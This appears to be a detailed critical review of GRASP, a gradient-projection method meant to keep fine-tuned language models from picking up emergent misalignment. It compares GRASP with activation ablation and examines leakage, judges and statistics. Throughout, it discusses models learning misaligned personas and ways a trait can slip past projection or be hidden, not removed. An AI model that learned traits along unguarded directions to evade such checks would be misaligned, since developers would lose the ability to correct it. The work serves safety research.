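Gilligan-Lee and colleagues do not explain how the projected gradient reaches A and B, and their paper does not link to code that would show this. Their general formula allows any set of parameters, so it would cover A and B. But their simplified version relies on the constraint at each site having a gradient of length one, which is true when the parameters are the entries of W but not when they are the entries of A and B.

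Repeating the Lagrange derivation for A and B gives the correct version. The adapter's contribution to uᵀWv is c times (Bᵀu)·(Av), a dot product of two vectors with r entries each. To keep it fixed to first order, the program has to subtract λc·u(Av)ᵀ from B's gradient and λc·(Bᵀu)vᵀ from A's, where

λ = (uᵀGAᵀAv + uᵀBBᵀGv) / (‖Av‖² + ‖Bᵀu‖²)

Passing G′ through the chain rule subtracts the same two matrices, with uᵀGv in place of λ. In the example, λ is 5 and uᵀGv is 4, which accounts for the 1 left over. The correct version is also slightly easier to compute, because it needs only the gradients of A and B, which LoRA computes anyway.

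The correct version can restrict an adapter more than the formula for W suggests. In the example, W changes by −η times a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (5, 5), so the update no longer links the second input to u either. The adapter's only input direction is (1, 1), so it can't respond to the second input without also responding to the first. At the start of training, the constraint removes one of the 32 dimensions in which a rank-32 adapter can write along u.

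### AdamW's rescaling

The second gap comes from the optimiser. AdamW scales each entry of the gradient separately, which can reintroduce a component along the removed direction. Suppose the removed direction u is (0.71, 0.71) and one column of the projected gradient is (1, −1), which is at right angles to u. If AdamW divides the first entry by 1 and the second by 2, the step becomes (1, −0.5), which has a component of 0.35 along u.

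Gilligan-Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint holds only approximately under AdamW, and attribute the leakage to running averages the optimiser built up before projection began. But GRASP projects from the first step of the new run, so a fresh optimiser has no such history. As the example shows, uneven scaling alone is enough to cause leakage. A remark in *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) addresses the same problem in another setting, and gives a bound under which the leakage is at most proportional to how uneven the scaling factors are and disappears if they are all equal.

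Chavan and colleagues found very large leakage in one experiment with full fine-tuning. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 60 steps on eight examples while protecting the top 99% of singular directions on both sides, then measured how much of the final weight change was in protected directions and how much worse the model became at predicting unrelated sentences.

| Where the projection acts | Change in protected directions | Rise in loss on other text |
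|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 98% | 13.0 |
| Gradient, before Adam | 69% | 0.72 |
| Gradient and final step | 0% | 3.28 |
| Final step, after Adam | 0% | 0.13 |

The 69% does not apply to GRASP. Subspace Tuning leaves only about one dimension in 10,000 free, so almost any disturbance falls in the protected dimensions. GRASP protects a single dimension per site, which a random disturbance would almost always miss. The second and third rows also show that the amount of leakage does not determine the effect on behaviour, since projecting twice eliminated the leakage but damaged the model more than projecting the gradient alone.

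Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*. They used QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a compressed base model; GRASP's experiments also use QLoRA. They taught a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to label sentiment with codes, and tried to preserve its answers to older prompts by removing any part of each step that would raise the loss on old examples. Without a constraint, the model still answered 5% of 23 older prompts correctly, averaged over eight runs. A single combined constraint preserved 98% of the answers when applied before Adam and 7% when applied after. On 120 other prompts with a stricter criterion, the figures were 55% before Adam and 4% after. Accuracy on the new task was above 90% in every case.

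Ma and colleagues recompute their constraint at every step from the loss on old examples, while Chavan and colleagues use fixed directions, as GRASP does. Either difference in method could explain the reversal, as could the choice of model or adapter, so a developer can't tell from either experiment where GRASP's projection should go. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues found that all 8,192 projected updates they checked satisfied the constraint within tolerance, yet the Mistral models kept only about 4% of their old answers.

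An optimiser can also be designed to avoid leakage. *Subspace Networks* (2025) modifies AdamW to use one scaling factor per matrix row, which keeps every update in a chosen subspace of inputs. This would suit a projection that removes everything read from v. It would not be enough for GRASP's rank-1 constraint, because u generally mixes several rows, which would still have different scaling factors.

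A simpler remedy, which would close both gaps, is to build the constraint into the model:

W = W₀ + c(BA − (uᵀBAv)uvᵀ)

Now uᵀWv equals uᵀW₀v whatever the optimiser does to A and B. The chain rule also projects the gradient automatically, since the gradient with respect to BA is c times G′. The extra computation is again a few inner products per token, and after training the developer can add the whole correction to the weights once.

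### Leakage at 196 sites

Whether leakage matters for GRASP is an empirical question, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues checked it on the adapters they trained on bad medical advice. The naive and GRASP adapters each trained for one epoch with the same hyperparameters. At each of the 196 sites, they measured

ρ = |uᵀΔWv| / ‖ΔW‖_F

which is 1 if the update consists only of the removed direction and 0 if it contains none of it.

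| Adapter | Mean ρ | Median ρ | Maximum ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.718 | 0.713 | 0.976 |
| GRASP | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.061 |

The mean fell by a factor of 49, and reductions at individual sites ranged from 18-fold to 515-fold. In terms of squared size, the removed direction makes up about half of a typical naive update but at most 0.4% of GRASP's update at any site. So the direction stayed out of the finished adapter, despite AdamW and regardless of how the program handled A and B. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe the leakage as "several orders of magnitude" smaller than the original component, which overstates a factor of 49. They don't report this check for the 32-billion-parameter coding model, which trained for up to three epochs.

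It is less clear how much of the drop the projection caused. The naive figure is high because u and v are the top singular vectors of the naive update itself. A second naive fine-tune would also match them less well, particularly if it started from a different random A. If A stayed frozen at a new random start, the extreme case, a rank-16 adapter on a matrix with 1,536 inputs (as most matrices in this model have) could typically reach a ρ of only √(16/1,536), or about 0.10, without any projection. GRASP's mean of 0.015 would then be about 7 times lower. Training does move A, so the true baseline is probably between 0.10 and 0.718. Measuring ρ for a second naive run would give this baseline.

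A low ρ also doesn't rule out that the model has learned the trait along another direction. An adapter that wrote all its output along u, but only in response to inputs orthogonal to v, would have a ρ of zero. Computing ‖uᵀΔW‖/‖ΔW‖_F from the same checkpoints could reveal at least this case, because the ratio measures everything the new adapter writes along u, whichever input it comes from. For the naive adapter, this ratio is identical to ρ. If it were much higher than 0.015 for GRASP's adapter, the adapter would have learned to produce the same output from other inputs.

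## How much unwanted behaviour does GRASP remove, and at what cost to the task?

GRASP kept the chosen direction out of the finished adapter wherever Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured it, but developers care about how the model behaves. They tested behaviour on three datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, and Reddit posts about personal finance that mostly lean politically right. For each dataset, they trained a naive model and a GRASP model, looked for the unwanted trait in answers to questions unrelated to the training data, and measured task performance separately.

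| Dataset | Measure | Before fine-tuning | Naive | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned, coherent answers only | – | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Insecure code | Misaligned, all answers | – | 59.1% | 0.0% |
| Insecure code | Task: vulnerable code | 39.9% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Medical advice | Misaligned, coherent answers only | – | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Medical advice | Misaligned, all answers | – | 2.5% | 0.6% |
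| Medical advice | Task: adherence (0–5) | – | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Reddit finance | Political score (0 = left, 1 = right) | 0.336 | 0.473 | 0.397 |
| Reddit finance | Task: financial content (0–5) | 1.69 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

A dash means no figure was given. For insecure code, the GRASP figures come from three epochs of training and the naive ones from two. The other models trained for one epoch. GRASP reduced the unwanted behaviour in all three experiments. The evidence that it did more than weaken the fine-tuning is fairly good for insecure code, less good for medical advice and poor for the Reddit posts.

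### Two misalignment rates for the same coding model

The first experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and the 6,000 insecure-code examples from Betley's group. Each trained model answered eight open-ended questions 100 times each. A judge model scored every answer for alignment from 0 to 100, and answers scoring below 30 counted as misaligned. The naive model's misalignment rate was 59.1% across all answers and 4.0% among those that a judge scored at least 50 for coherence.

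The coherence filter exists because gibberish or a refusal can get a low alignment score without containing anything harmful, as *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains. Gilligan-Lee's group calls the unfiltered measure the Betley protocol. That name is misleading because Betley's group also required a coherence score of at least 50, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. So the 59.1% is not comparable with most published rates of emergent misalignment.

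The 4.0% may rest on very few answers. The unfiltered rate corresponds to 473 low-scoring answers out of 800. Let n be the number of answers that passed the filter. If both measures use the same alignment scores, 0.04n of these answers scored below 30, and the filter removed the other 473 − 0.04n low-scoring ones. Therefore

n ≤ 800 − (473 − 0.04n), so n ≤ 341

At most 341 answers passed the filter, and at most 14 of those were misaligned. This assumes that the filtered rate is a share of the answers that passed, as a note to the medical results indicates. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that such a filter can leave a skewed sample when many answers are incoherent. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the removed answers in the total and counting them as harmless. Counted this way, the naive coding model's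 rate would be at most about 1.7%.

Most of the low-scoring answers that GRASP eliminated were therefore ones that the filter did not count as misalignment. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues do not describe them. Many were probably code. A coding model trained on nothing but code may well answer a question about boredom with a script, and a judge looking for human values may give that script a low score. Dubiński and colleagues used a separate judge to detect code, and in several of their experiments they excluded such answers. The medical experiment fits this explanation, because its training data are chats and the two rates are nearly the same. (The filtered rate can even be the higher one, since the filter also removes harmless answers from the total.)

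If the answers were code, GRASP mostly suppressed a habit of answering everything in code. That habit would also be a shortcut, and every training example shares it, but it isn't malicious. The habit and coherent misalignment can change separately, since two epochs of projection with the labelled direction lowered the unfiltered rate far more than the filtered one. GRASP brought both rates to zero, so it evidently suppressed the coherent misalignment too.

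### The price in vulnerable code

On the held-out prompts, the GRASP model wrote vulnerable code 92.3% of the time and the naive model 93.9%. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe GRASP's rate as 98% of the naive model's. Before fine-tuning, the model already wrote vulnerable code 39.9% of the time, so naive training added 54.0 points and GRASP added 52.4. By that measure GRASP kept 97% of the gain, which is hardly different from 98%. With 1,000 prompts, the 1.6-point gap between the two models could easily be chance.

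The harm to task performance is clearer at equal training length. After two epochs, GRASP had reached only 86.2%, a gain 86% as large as that of naive fine-tuning, and this difference is far too large to be sampling error. So projection slowed learning of the task, and a third epoch made up most of the difference.

Gilligan-Lee's group does not explain how it decided whether code was vulnerable. For the same dataset, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how insecure each completion was and told it that incorrect code was fine. Ratings made under those instructions would not show whether projection had made the code less likely to run.

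The reported training length is also inconsistent. The naive run took 750 steps of 32 examples each, or 24,000 examples, which is four passes over the dataset, but Gilligan-Lee's group reports about two epochs. The comparison is fair if they counted the GRASP epochs in the same way. But if the naive model made four passes and the GRASP model only two or three, the longer training could explain some of the naive model's misalignment, because Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment usually appears late in training.

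### A task score for bad medical advice

The second experiment used a much smaller chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and 7,049 chats written by GPT-4o in which a warm, confident assistant gives medical advice with subtle errors. It used the same eight test questions as before. GRASP reduced the filtered misalignment rate from the naive rate of 2.7% to 0.5%.

For the task score, each model answered each of 50 held-out medical prompts three times. GPT-4o then rated, from 0 to 5, how closely the answers followed the instructions behind the training conversations. Those instructions asked for wrong but plausible advice, so correct advice would get a low score. Gilligan-Lee's group chose this measure because the training task is itself a form of misbehaviour, and accuracy would penalise a model for learning it. They wanted a model that still gave subtly bad advice on medical questions and behaved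 normally everywhere else.

This is a reasonable way to test whether GRASP can separate a narrow behaviour from a broad one, but it is less relevant to what developers need. A company that discovered errors in its medical training data would want the errors gone, and a GRASP model with a perfect adherence score would still endanger patients. The insecure-code experiment has the same limitation, since its task is to write code with security holes. Only the Reddit experiment has a task that someone might want a model to do.

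The naive and GRASP models both scored 2.28 for adherence. With 150 answers each, an exact match is partly luck. If the individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.5, the two averages could differ by about 0.34 through chance alone. It is unclear how much of the 2.28 came from fine-tuning, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model makes plenty of medical mistakes on its own and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues give no adherence score for the model before fine-tuning. The naive score is not an upper limit, since one of the activation-ablation methods scored 2.85.

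The average covers only answers that engaged with the question, so it would not reflect the difference if the GRASP model had declined or rambled more often on medical prompts. The model refused only 10 times out of 800 on the general questions, which is some indirect reassurance.

### A political score that can rise without right-wing answers

For the third experiment, Gilligan-Lee's group filtered 250,000 Reddit finance documents down to 16,358 and had GPT-4o classify the political lean of each. The training set combined all 2,385 right-leaning documents with 1,022 neutral ones. After one epoch of training, the same 1.5-billion-parameter chat model wrote 600 continuations on political topics unrelated to finance, such as immigration, healthcare and gun control.

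GPT-4o labelled each continuation as right, left, neutral or mixed. The paper calls the resulting number the probability of a right-leaning response, but it is really an average in which right counts as 1, left as 0, and neutral or mixed as 0.5. If R and L are the shares of right-leaning and left-leaning answers, then

score = 0.5 + (R − L)/2

Before fine-tuning, the score was 0.336, so left-leaning answers outnumbered right-leaning ones by 33 percentage points. Naive training raised the score by 0.137 and reduced this lead to 5 points. With GRASP, the score rose by 0.061, 55% less, and the lead fell to 21 points.

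The naive model's score of 0.473 doesn't measure how many answers leaned right. About the same score could come from 47% right-leaning and 53% left-leaning answers, or from 95% neutral and 5% left-leaning answers with none leaning right. Some of the drift could therefore be left-leaning answers becoming neutral, which is a plausible effect of 1,022 neutral documents. The one published example does show a clear slant. The prompt was an unfinished sentence on the proper role of government, and the naive model's continuation claimed that some legislators were "trying to force all Americans into socialism". The GRASP model's continuation discussed protection from powerful people and the state, without accusing anyone.

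GRASP is designed to keep the model at its pretrained position, which is well to the left of the midpoint on this judge's scale. The naive model is closer to the midpoint of 0.5, so a developer who wanted even-handed answers rather than unchanged ones might not count all of the drift as damage.

The task results are the weakest part of the experiment. GPT-4o scored the financial substance of 150 answers to personal finance questions from 0 to 5, with instructions to ignore tone and politics. The model scored 1.69 before fine-tuning on Reddit posts, 0.77 after naive fine-tuning, and 0.99 after fine-tuning with GRASP. Gilligan-Lee's group emphasises GRASP's advantage over naive fine-tuning, but GRASP recovered only about a quarter of the loss. On both measures in this experiment, the developer would have done better not to fine-tune.

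Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that GRASP removes the link between the political slant and the task while leaving the model able to engage with the finance. A simpler explanation is that the GRASP model learned less from the Reddit posts, since less of the same training would also move both scores part of the way back to their starting points. Comparing how well the two models predict unseen Reddit finance posts could distinguish these explanations, as could testing a naive model trained for fewer steps, but the paper reports neither test.

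The run was also very short. An epoch takes about 107 steps at 32 examples per step, and the learning rate reached its full value only after the first 100. The naive and GRASP models had the same schedule, so this does not bias the comparison, but the result may not hold with longer training.

### Could the differences be chance?

In the medical experiment, the naive model gave roughly 22 misaligned answers out of 800 (2.7%), and the GRASP model gave roughly 4 (0.5%). If every answer were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be 1.8% to 4.1% for the naive model and 0.2% to 1.3% for GRASP, and a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 2,000 experiments. The size of the reduction is much less certain, as the data are consistent with anything from twofold to twentyfold. For the coding model, zero misaligned answers out of 800 suggests a true rate below about 0.4%.

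But the answers are not independent, because there are 100 for each question. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* therefore treats each question as a single observation. In the 14-billion-parameter model it studies, the misalignment rate ranged from zero on some questions to nearly half on others. If GRASP reduced misalignment on all eight questions, a sign test would give a p-value of 1/128. If all 22 misaligned answers came from two questions, the experiment would show little about GRASP's effect beyond those two. Gilligan-Lee's group does not break down the results by question.

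The paper also doesn't report repeated training runs or confidence intervals. Results can vary widely between runs. Schreiber and Goldstein found three models that became significantly misaligned in only one of two runs. In one of these, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the effect on a ten-point scale was 0.99 in the first run and 2.06 in the second. Dubiński and colleagues trained three to ten models per condition for most of their comparisons. GRASP did better than naive training on three datasets, which makes it less likely that its advantage came from a lucky run, but a second run of the medical experiment could easily have given a threefold or tenfold reduction.

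### The model judges and their eight questions

Language models scored the misalignment, adherence, politics and financial content in these experiments, and the paper reports no comparison with human raters. The choice of judge can matter as much as the effect GRASP is supposed to have. In *Position*, a critique of research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers in several ways and found misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted as misaligned. The treatment of threshold scores can make a difference because judges tend to use only a few round numbers. The judge in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* used about ten different alignment scores.

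Some of the four answers still flagged after GRASP in the medical experiment could be the judge's errors. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* compared its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, with human raters on 320 answers, and the judge correctly cleared 98.9% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about nine of 800 harmless answers. The judge in the GRASP experiments evidently flagged answers less readily, since it flagged none of the 800 from the projected coding model. As long as the same judge scored the models with and without GRASP, such errors would mainly make the size of the reduction less certain and would not create a reduction where there was none.

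A misalignment rate of 0.0% on the eight questions does not rule out other bad behaviour. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 test items. Averaged over the models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the standard eight questions, but discriminatory answers rose by 18% of the maximum possible increase. A rise from 20% to about 34%, for example, would be an increase of this size. Their training was gentler than GRASP's, with a fifth of the learning rate. A wider test would show whether GRASP's coding model has problems that the eight questions miss.

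### Harmless data and shorter training

Rates of 2.7% and 4.0% are low enough that harmless training data might produce them. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 conversations about unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture. On the same eight questions, 5.88% of its coherent answers were misaligned. After training on 200 harmless answers that mentioned manure, stool samples and the like, 4.52% were. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (Hao and Andrews, 2026) reports the same pattern for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on ordinary datasets. After reading the answers themselves, Hao and Andrews concluded that the standard method counts too many as emergent misalignment.

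The educational version of the insecure-code data gives a closer comparison. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, models trained on it gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for models trained on the malicious version. That paper used different models and judges from GRASP's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Even so, a rate of 4.0% after naive training is weak evidence for a malicious persona. GRASP clearly removed something, but to find out whether it was specific to the bad data, Gilligan-Lee's group would have to run the same test on a model trained on secure code or sound medical advice.

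They also did not compare GRASP with stopping training earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint at which a model trained on insecure code was not yet significantly more misaligned than one trained on secure code. In the seven runs that eventually became misaligned, the model at this checkpoint had on average 93% of its final coding skill (range 75% to 100%). They could not save checkpoints for GPT-4o, but a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. GRASP kept 97% of the naive gain, which looks slightly better than early stopping, and eliminated misalignment, which looks better than the lower learning rate, but the models and tests differ.

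Early stopping takes less than one full training run, while GRASP needs a complete naive run before the real training starts. But early stopping requires someone to test each checkpoint for misalignment, so they have to know what to look for. GRASP selects its direction without that knowledge, which is the main reason to use it for shortcuts that nobody has noticed yet.

That advantage depends on GRASP working on datasets that weren't chosen to suit it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose all three of their datasets because the method's assumptions plausibly hold for them. They report spectra for the two small models but not for the 32-billion-parameter coding model, so the largest behavioural effect comes from the one experiment without a measured spectral gap. No other group appears to have published a replication. A useful first step would be to test intermediate checkpoints from the naive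 coding run. If one of them wrote vulnerable code 92% of the time and gave no misaligned answers, the projection would have been unnecessary in that experiment.

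## Where in the network should the projection act?

GRASP removes directions from the weight gradients during training, at every matrix that has an adapter. A developer could instead remove a direction from the model's activations, do so only when the finished model generates text, or limit the removal to a few layers. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tried some of these alternatives and concluded that gradients are the better place to intervene. However, in an experiment on a 14-billion-parameter model, removing a persona subspace from the activations eliminated misalignment, but removing it from the weight gradients changed nothing. The experiments removed different directions, so their results conflict less than they appear to.

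### Deleting a direction from activations

Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed the main alternative, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), in 2025. CAFT first compares the activations of an ordinarily fine-tuned model with those of the base model. One version uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions that account for most of the variation. Another uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that splits activations into many features, ideally with one meaning each. A person inspects the candidates and picks those that seem related to the unwanted trait. The developer then fine-tunes the base model again, deleting the chosen directions from the residual stream only during training.

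The deletion is a projection of the activations. If the columns of Q are the chosen directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, a small function at some layer (a hook) replaces the activation h with

h − QQᵀh

Suppose the pretrained activation contains 5 units of a single spurious direction u, and ordinary fine-tuning would raise this to 8. With the hook in place, later layers receive 0 units in either case. Writing more of u therefore no longer lowers the loss, so training does not push the model to do so.

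The gradients show this too. On the way back through the hook, the gradient δ also loses its component along Q. The last matrix that writes to the residual stream before the hook therefore gets the gradient

(I − QQᵀ)δxᵀ

which is the output-side projection from the comparison of GRASP's formula with its stricter relatives. The matrices that read the stream just after the hook receive inputs without u, so they can learn almost no new response to it. (A normalisation step in between makes this approximate.) Activation ablation thus restricts what the weights can learn on both sides of the hook, and it also changes what the model computes during training. Later layers have to manage without the 5 units from pretraining, which GRASP would have left in place.

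Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object to ablation for this reason. But in CAFT, removing the hook after training restores the 5 units, so the objection applies in full only to ablation at generation time. CAFT may still have a milder drawback, since the model learns its task with part of its activations missing and then has to perform it with that part restored.

Subtracting a fixed amount of u differs from deleting it, and can strengthen the trait it is meant to suppress. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned two Qwen models on bad medical advice while pushing their activations away from a misalignment direction. Misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter one. Pushing in random directions left it at or below its usual level. The weights probably compensated for the push. If the program subtracts 3 units of u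 at every step, the weights can learn to add 3 units back, and these remain when the subtraction stops. Deletion removes anything the weights add along u before it gets past the hook, so there is nothing to compensate for. Runjin Chen and colleagues had already used the same effect in reverse in 2025. They added the unwanted vector during training, which removed the pressure to learn it, and left it out afterwards.

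### CAFT on insecure code

On the 32-billion-parameter coding model, 4.0% of coherent answers were misaligned after naive fine-tuning, compared with 0.5% after CAFT with PCA directions and 2.4% after CAFT with SAE directions. The task score is the share of test prompts on which the model wrote vulnerable code, and it was 84.8% with PCA directions and 87.3% with SAE directions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report that GRASP beats both versions of CAFT on both measures. This is true of the three-epoch run, but after two epochs GRASP's task score was 86.2%, which is higher than CAFT's with PCA directions and lower than CAFT's with SAE directions.

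The CAFT figures appear to be the ones Casademunt's group published, since the comparison gives no unfiltered misalignment rate for them. So it's unclear whether a third epoch would have helped CAFT as it helped GRASP. The difference in misalignment between GRASP and the PCA version is also tiny. If the 0.5% comes from 800 answers, it represents four answers.

GRASP's clearer advantage is that nobody has to choose the directions. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Casademunt's group also tried deleting the leading principal components without a person selecting them, which removed the misalignment but also destroyed the intended task. GRASP also picks its directions automatically, but the coding model kept nearly all of its task performance. One reason could be that GRASP removes so little from each matrix, whereas ablation deletes everything the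 residual stream carries along a direction.

CAFT has been tried more widely, though. Drake and Eberstadt cite a roughly sixfold reduction in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, whereas the GRASP experiments used only Qwen models. Casademunt's group also reported that adding 100 harmless answers to the training data worked equally well and was much simpler. So both methods matter mainly to developers who can't change their data or don't know what to add.

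### Ten layers against 196 matrices

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues built two activation baselines of their own from the top singular directions of the naive adapter. One deletes the directions during training, as CAFT does, and the other deletes them from the naive model's activations during generation. The table compares both with GRASP on the medical and political data. Misalignment rates exclude incoherent answers, and drift is the rise in the political score from its level before fine-tuning.

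| Intervention | Misaligned (medical) | Adherence, 0–5 (medical) | Political drift | Financial content, 0–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (naive) | 2.7% | 2.28 | 0.137 | 0.77 |
| Activations, during training | 1.3% | 2.85 | 0.123 | 0.87 |
| Activations, at generation | 0.3% | 1.18 | 0.080 | 0.82 |
| Gradients, during training (GRASP) | 0.5% | 2.28 | 0.061 | 0.99 |

Ablation at generation time gave the lowest misalignment on the medical data, but it damaged the model. The model refused to answer 65 of the 800 general questions, compared with 10 for GRASP, and the 0.3% misalignment rate excludes those refusals. It engaged with only 33% of the medical questions, and its answers followed the training style much less closely. Such damage would be expected from deleting directions the model is using as it generates.

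GRASP and ablation during training are closer than Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest when they credit GRASP with the best trade-off. Ablation during training produced about 10 misaligned answers (1.3%), and GRASP produced about 4. A difference of that size would arise by chance roughly one time in five. Ablation during training also scored 0.57 points higher on adherence, which is probably more than chance. So on the medical data, GRASP may remove more of the unwanted trait, but ablation probably retains more of the trained behaviour.

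On the political data, ablation during training barely changed the score, which differs from the naive model's by 0.014. With 600 answers per model, chance alone can produce a difference of almost 0.06 if opinions are strongly divided. GRASP's lead of 0.019 over ablation at generation time is also small enough to be chance. Its lead over ablation during training is 0.062, so that comparison does favour projecting gradients.

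But these experiments changed more than where the projection acted. Each layer of a Qwen model has seven matrices with adapters, four in attention (query, key, value and output) and three in the feed-forward part (gate, up and down). Only the attention output and down matrices write to the residual stream. For the other five, the output vector u belongs to a space inside the layer, so deleting it from the residual stream would make no sense. GRASP constrained all 196 matrices, 56 of which write to the stream. The activation baselines deleted one direction in each of 10 layers, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues took those directions from the attention output matrices.

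The baselines relied on labelled texts to choose their layers, which GRASP didn't need, but they acted in far fewer places. GRASP's advantage could come from working on gradients or from covering the whole network. Running GRASP on only the attention output matrices of the same 10 layers would separate these explanations.

GRASP may not need all 196 sites either. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looked for the attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) that matter most for misalignment in models trained on different kinds of bad advice. Three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every model, and activations from one model at those locations could partly replace another's. If a few locations account for most of the trait, a developer could project only there and avoid interfering with the task elsewhere. However, a head that is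 important for expressing the trait isn't necessarily where training introduces it.

### A persona subspace from the frozen model

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, by the independent researcher Mohammed Suhail Nadaf, contains the most detailed comparison of activations and gradients. Nadaf took the directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. The model first wrote an answer under neutral instructions. It then read this answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as cautious. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations reflected the prompts' descriptions of the writer. An SVD of many such differences gave up to four directions at each of three middle layers (18, 24 and 30 of 48).

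Nadaf then trained adapters on reckless financial advice and tested them on 83 questions, including the standard eight. The table gives two outcomes. An answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent, is not about finance and scores below 30 for alignment. Adherence is the share of coherent answers about finance that score below 50, so a high value means the model learned to give reckless advice.

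| Matrices trained | Intervention during training | Misaligned | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven types | None | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| All seven types | Persona subspace deleted from activations | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| All seven types | Random subspace deleted from activations | 27.5% | 0.894 |
| Two types | None | 26.7% | 0.801 |
| Two types | Persona subspace removed from gradients | 26.6% | 0.819 |
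| Two types | Only the persona subspace kept in gradients | 11.5% | 0.507 |

Deleting the persona subspace from activations prevented misalignment in the first tests. With the hooks switched off, none of 2,100 answers from three training runs was misaligned, and the answers became more coherent. The subspace overlaps considerably with a direction for the model's ordinary assistant character, but the result was the same after Nadaf removed the overlap. A second epoch of training brought back almost no misalignment (0.024%).

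As with GRASP, a random control is a weak test here, because four random directions out of 5,120 hold only about 0.08% of an activation's squared length, while the persona subspace holds much more. A better control would delete another subspace that the model uses just as much. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) partly does this for a model that predicts deaths from hospital notes. Blocking features related to artifacts of the records improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. In that case, the effect depended on what the features meant and not just on their number.

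### Losing the trained behaviour too

Deleting the subspace also eliminated the reckless financial advice. Adherence fell by 90 points, while Nadaf had decided beforehand to accept a loss of at most 5. The intervention therefore failed as a way to remove a side effect while keeping the task.

Misalignment and adherence both depend on the same alignment score, so anything that makes all answers more aligned lowers both. The 0.000 therefore doesn't show whether the model lost a structure specific to misalignment or the ability to play any bad character. A model trained on good medical advice kept an adherence of 1.000 under the same deletion, but that isn't reassuring, because an aligned answer counts as adherent for that model.

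Alternatively, the model may have learned to give reckless advice only when the persona component was absent, as it was during training. The weights adapted to activations without that component, which returned when the hooks were removed. Testing the model with the hooks still on would reveal this, but none of Nadaf's runs did. If the model gave reckless advice in that test, the deletion would have hidden the behaviour rather than prevented it.

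Activation ablation can leave the task mostly intact. With CAFT, the coding model kept most of its tendency to write insecure code. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which deleting a misalignment direction throughout LoRA training on insecure code reduced misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while deleting a random direction reduced it only to 4.4%. The model still learned to write insecure code. Careless programmers and teachers also write such code, so a model can produce it without a malicious persona. Reckless financial advice is much harder to separate from the persona of a reckless adviser. How much ablation harms the task probably depends on how closely the task is related to the trait, and the same should hold for GRASP.

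Deleting the subspace only at generation time did much less. When Nadaf removed it from the activations of a published misaligned model, the misalignment rate fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, while removing a random subspace left it at 28.2%. In the GRASP experiments, by contrast, ablation at generation time reduced the trait more than ablation during training. The source of the directions may explain the difference. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues took theirs from the naive adapter and deleted them from that same model, which had learned to use them. A model trained without those directions can learn the trait along others. Nadaf's subspace existed before fine-tuning, so training may normally build on it, but a fine-tuned model evidently has other ways to express the trait.

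### The null result in the weight gradients

For the gradient experiment, Nadaf trained only the two types of matrix that write to the residual stream. The directions from the three layers, at most 12 in total, became the columns of a matrix U. At every step, the program replaced the gradient of the LoRA matrix B with

(I − UUᵀ)∇B

Here ∇B is the ordinary gradient of the loss with respect to B. This output-side projection suits LoRA well because the adapter's output along a direction u is uᵀBAx, so if B has no component along u, the adapter can't write along u whatever A contains. The projection is also much stricter than GRASP's rank-1 projection, but misalignment was 26.6% with it and 26.7% without it.

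The same subspace can be essential in the activations and irrelevant in the gradients because projecting the gradients only stops the adapter from writing along u directly. The frozen pretrained matrices can still do so. Suppose the adapter in layer 10 learns to write one unit along another direction w, and a pretrained matrix in layer 15 turns each unit of w into three units of u. The activations at layer 18 then contain three more units of u, although no update wrote along it. An activation hook deletes those units no matter which matrix produced them. This explanation is an inference from how the network works, but an easy check would be to measure how far the gradient-projected model's activations moved along u.

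GRASP has the same loophole, since it also leaves the frozen matrices unchanged. But it covers all five types of matrix that read from the residual stream, and it blocks links that a naive run is known to have learned, which may make it harder for training to find ways around the projection.

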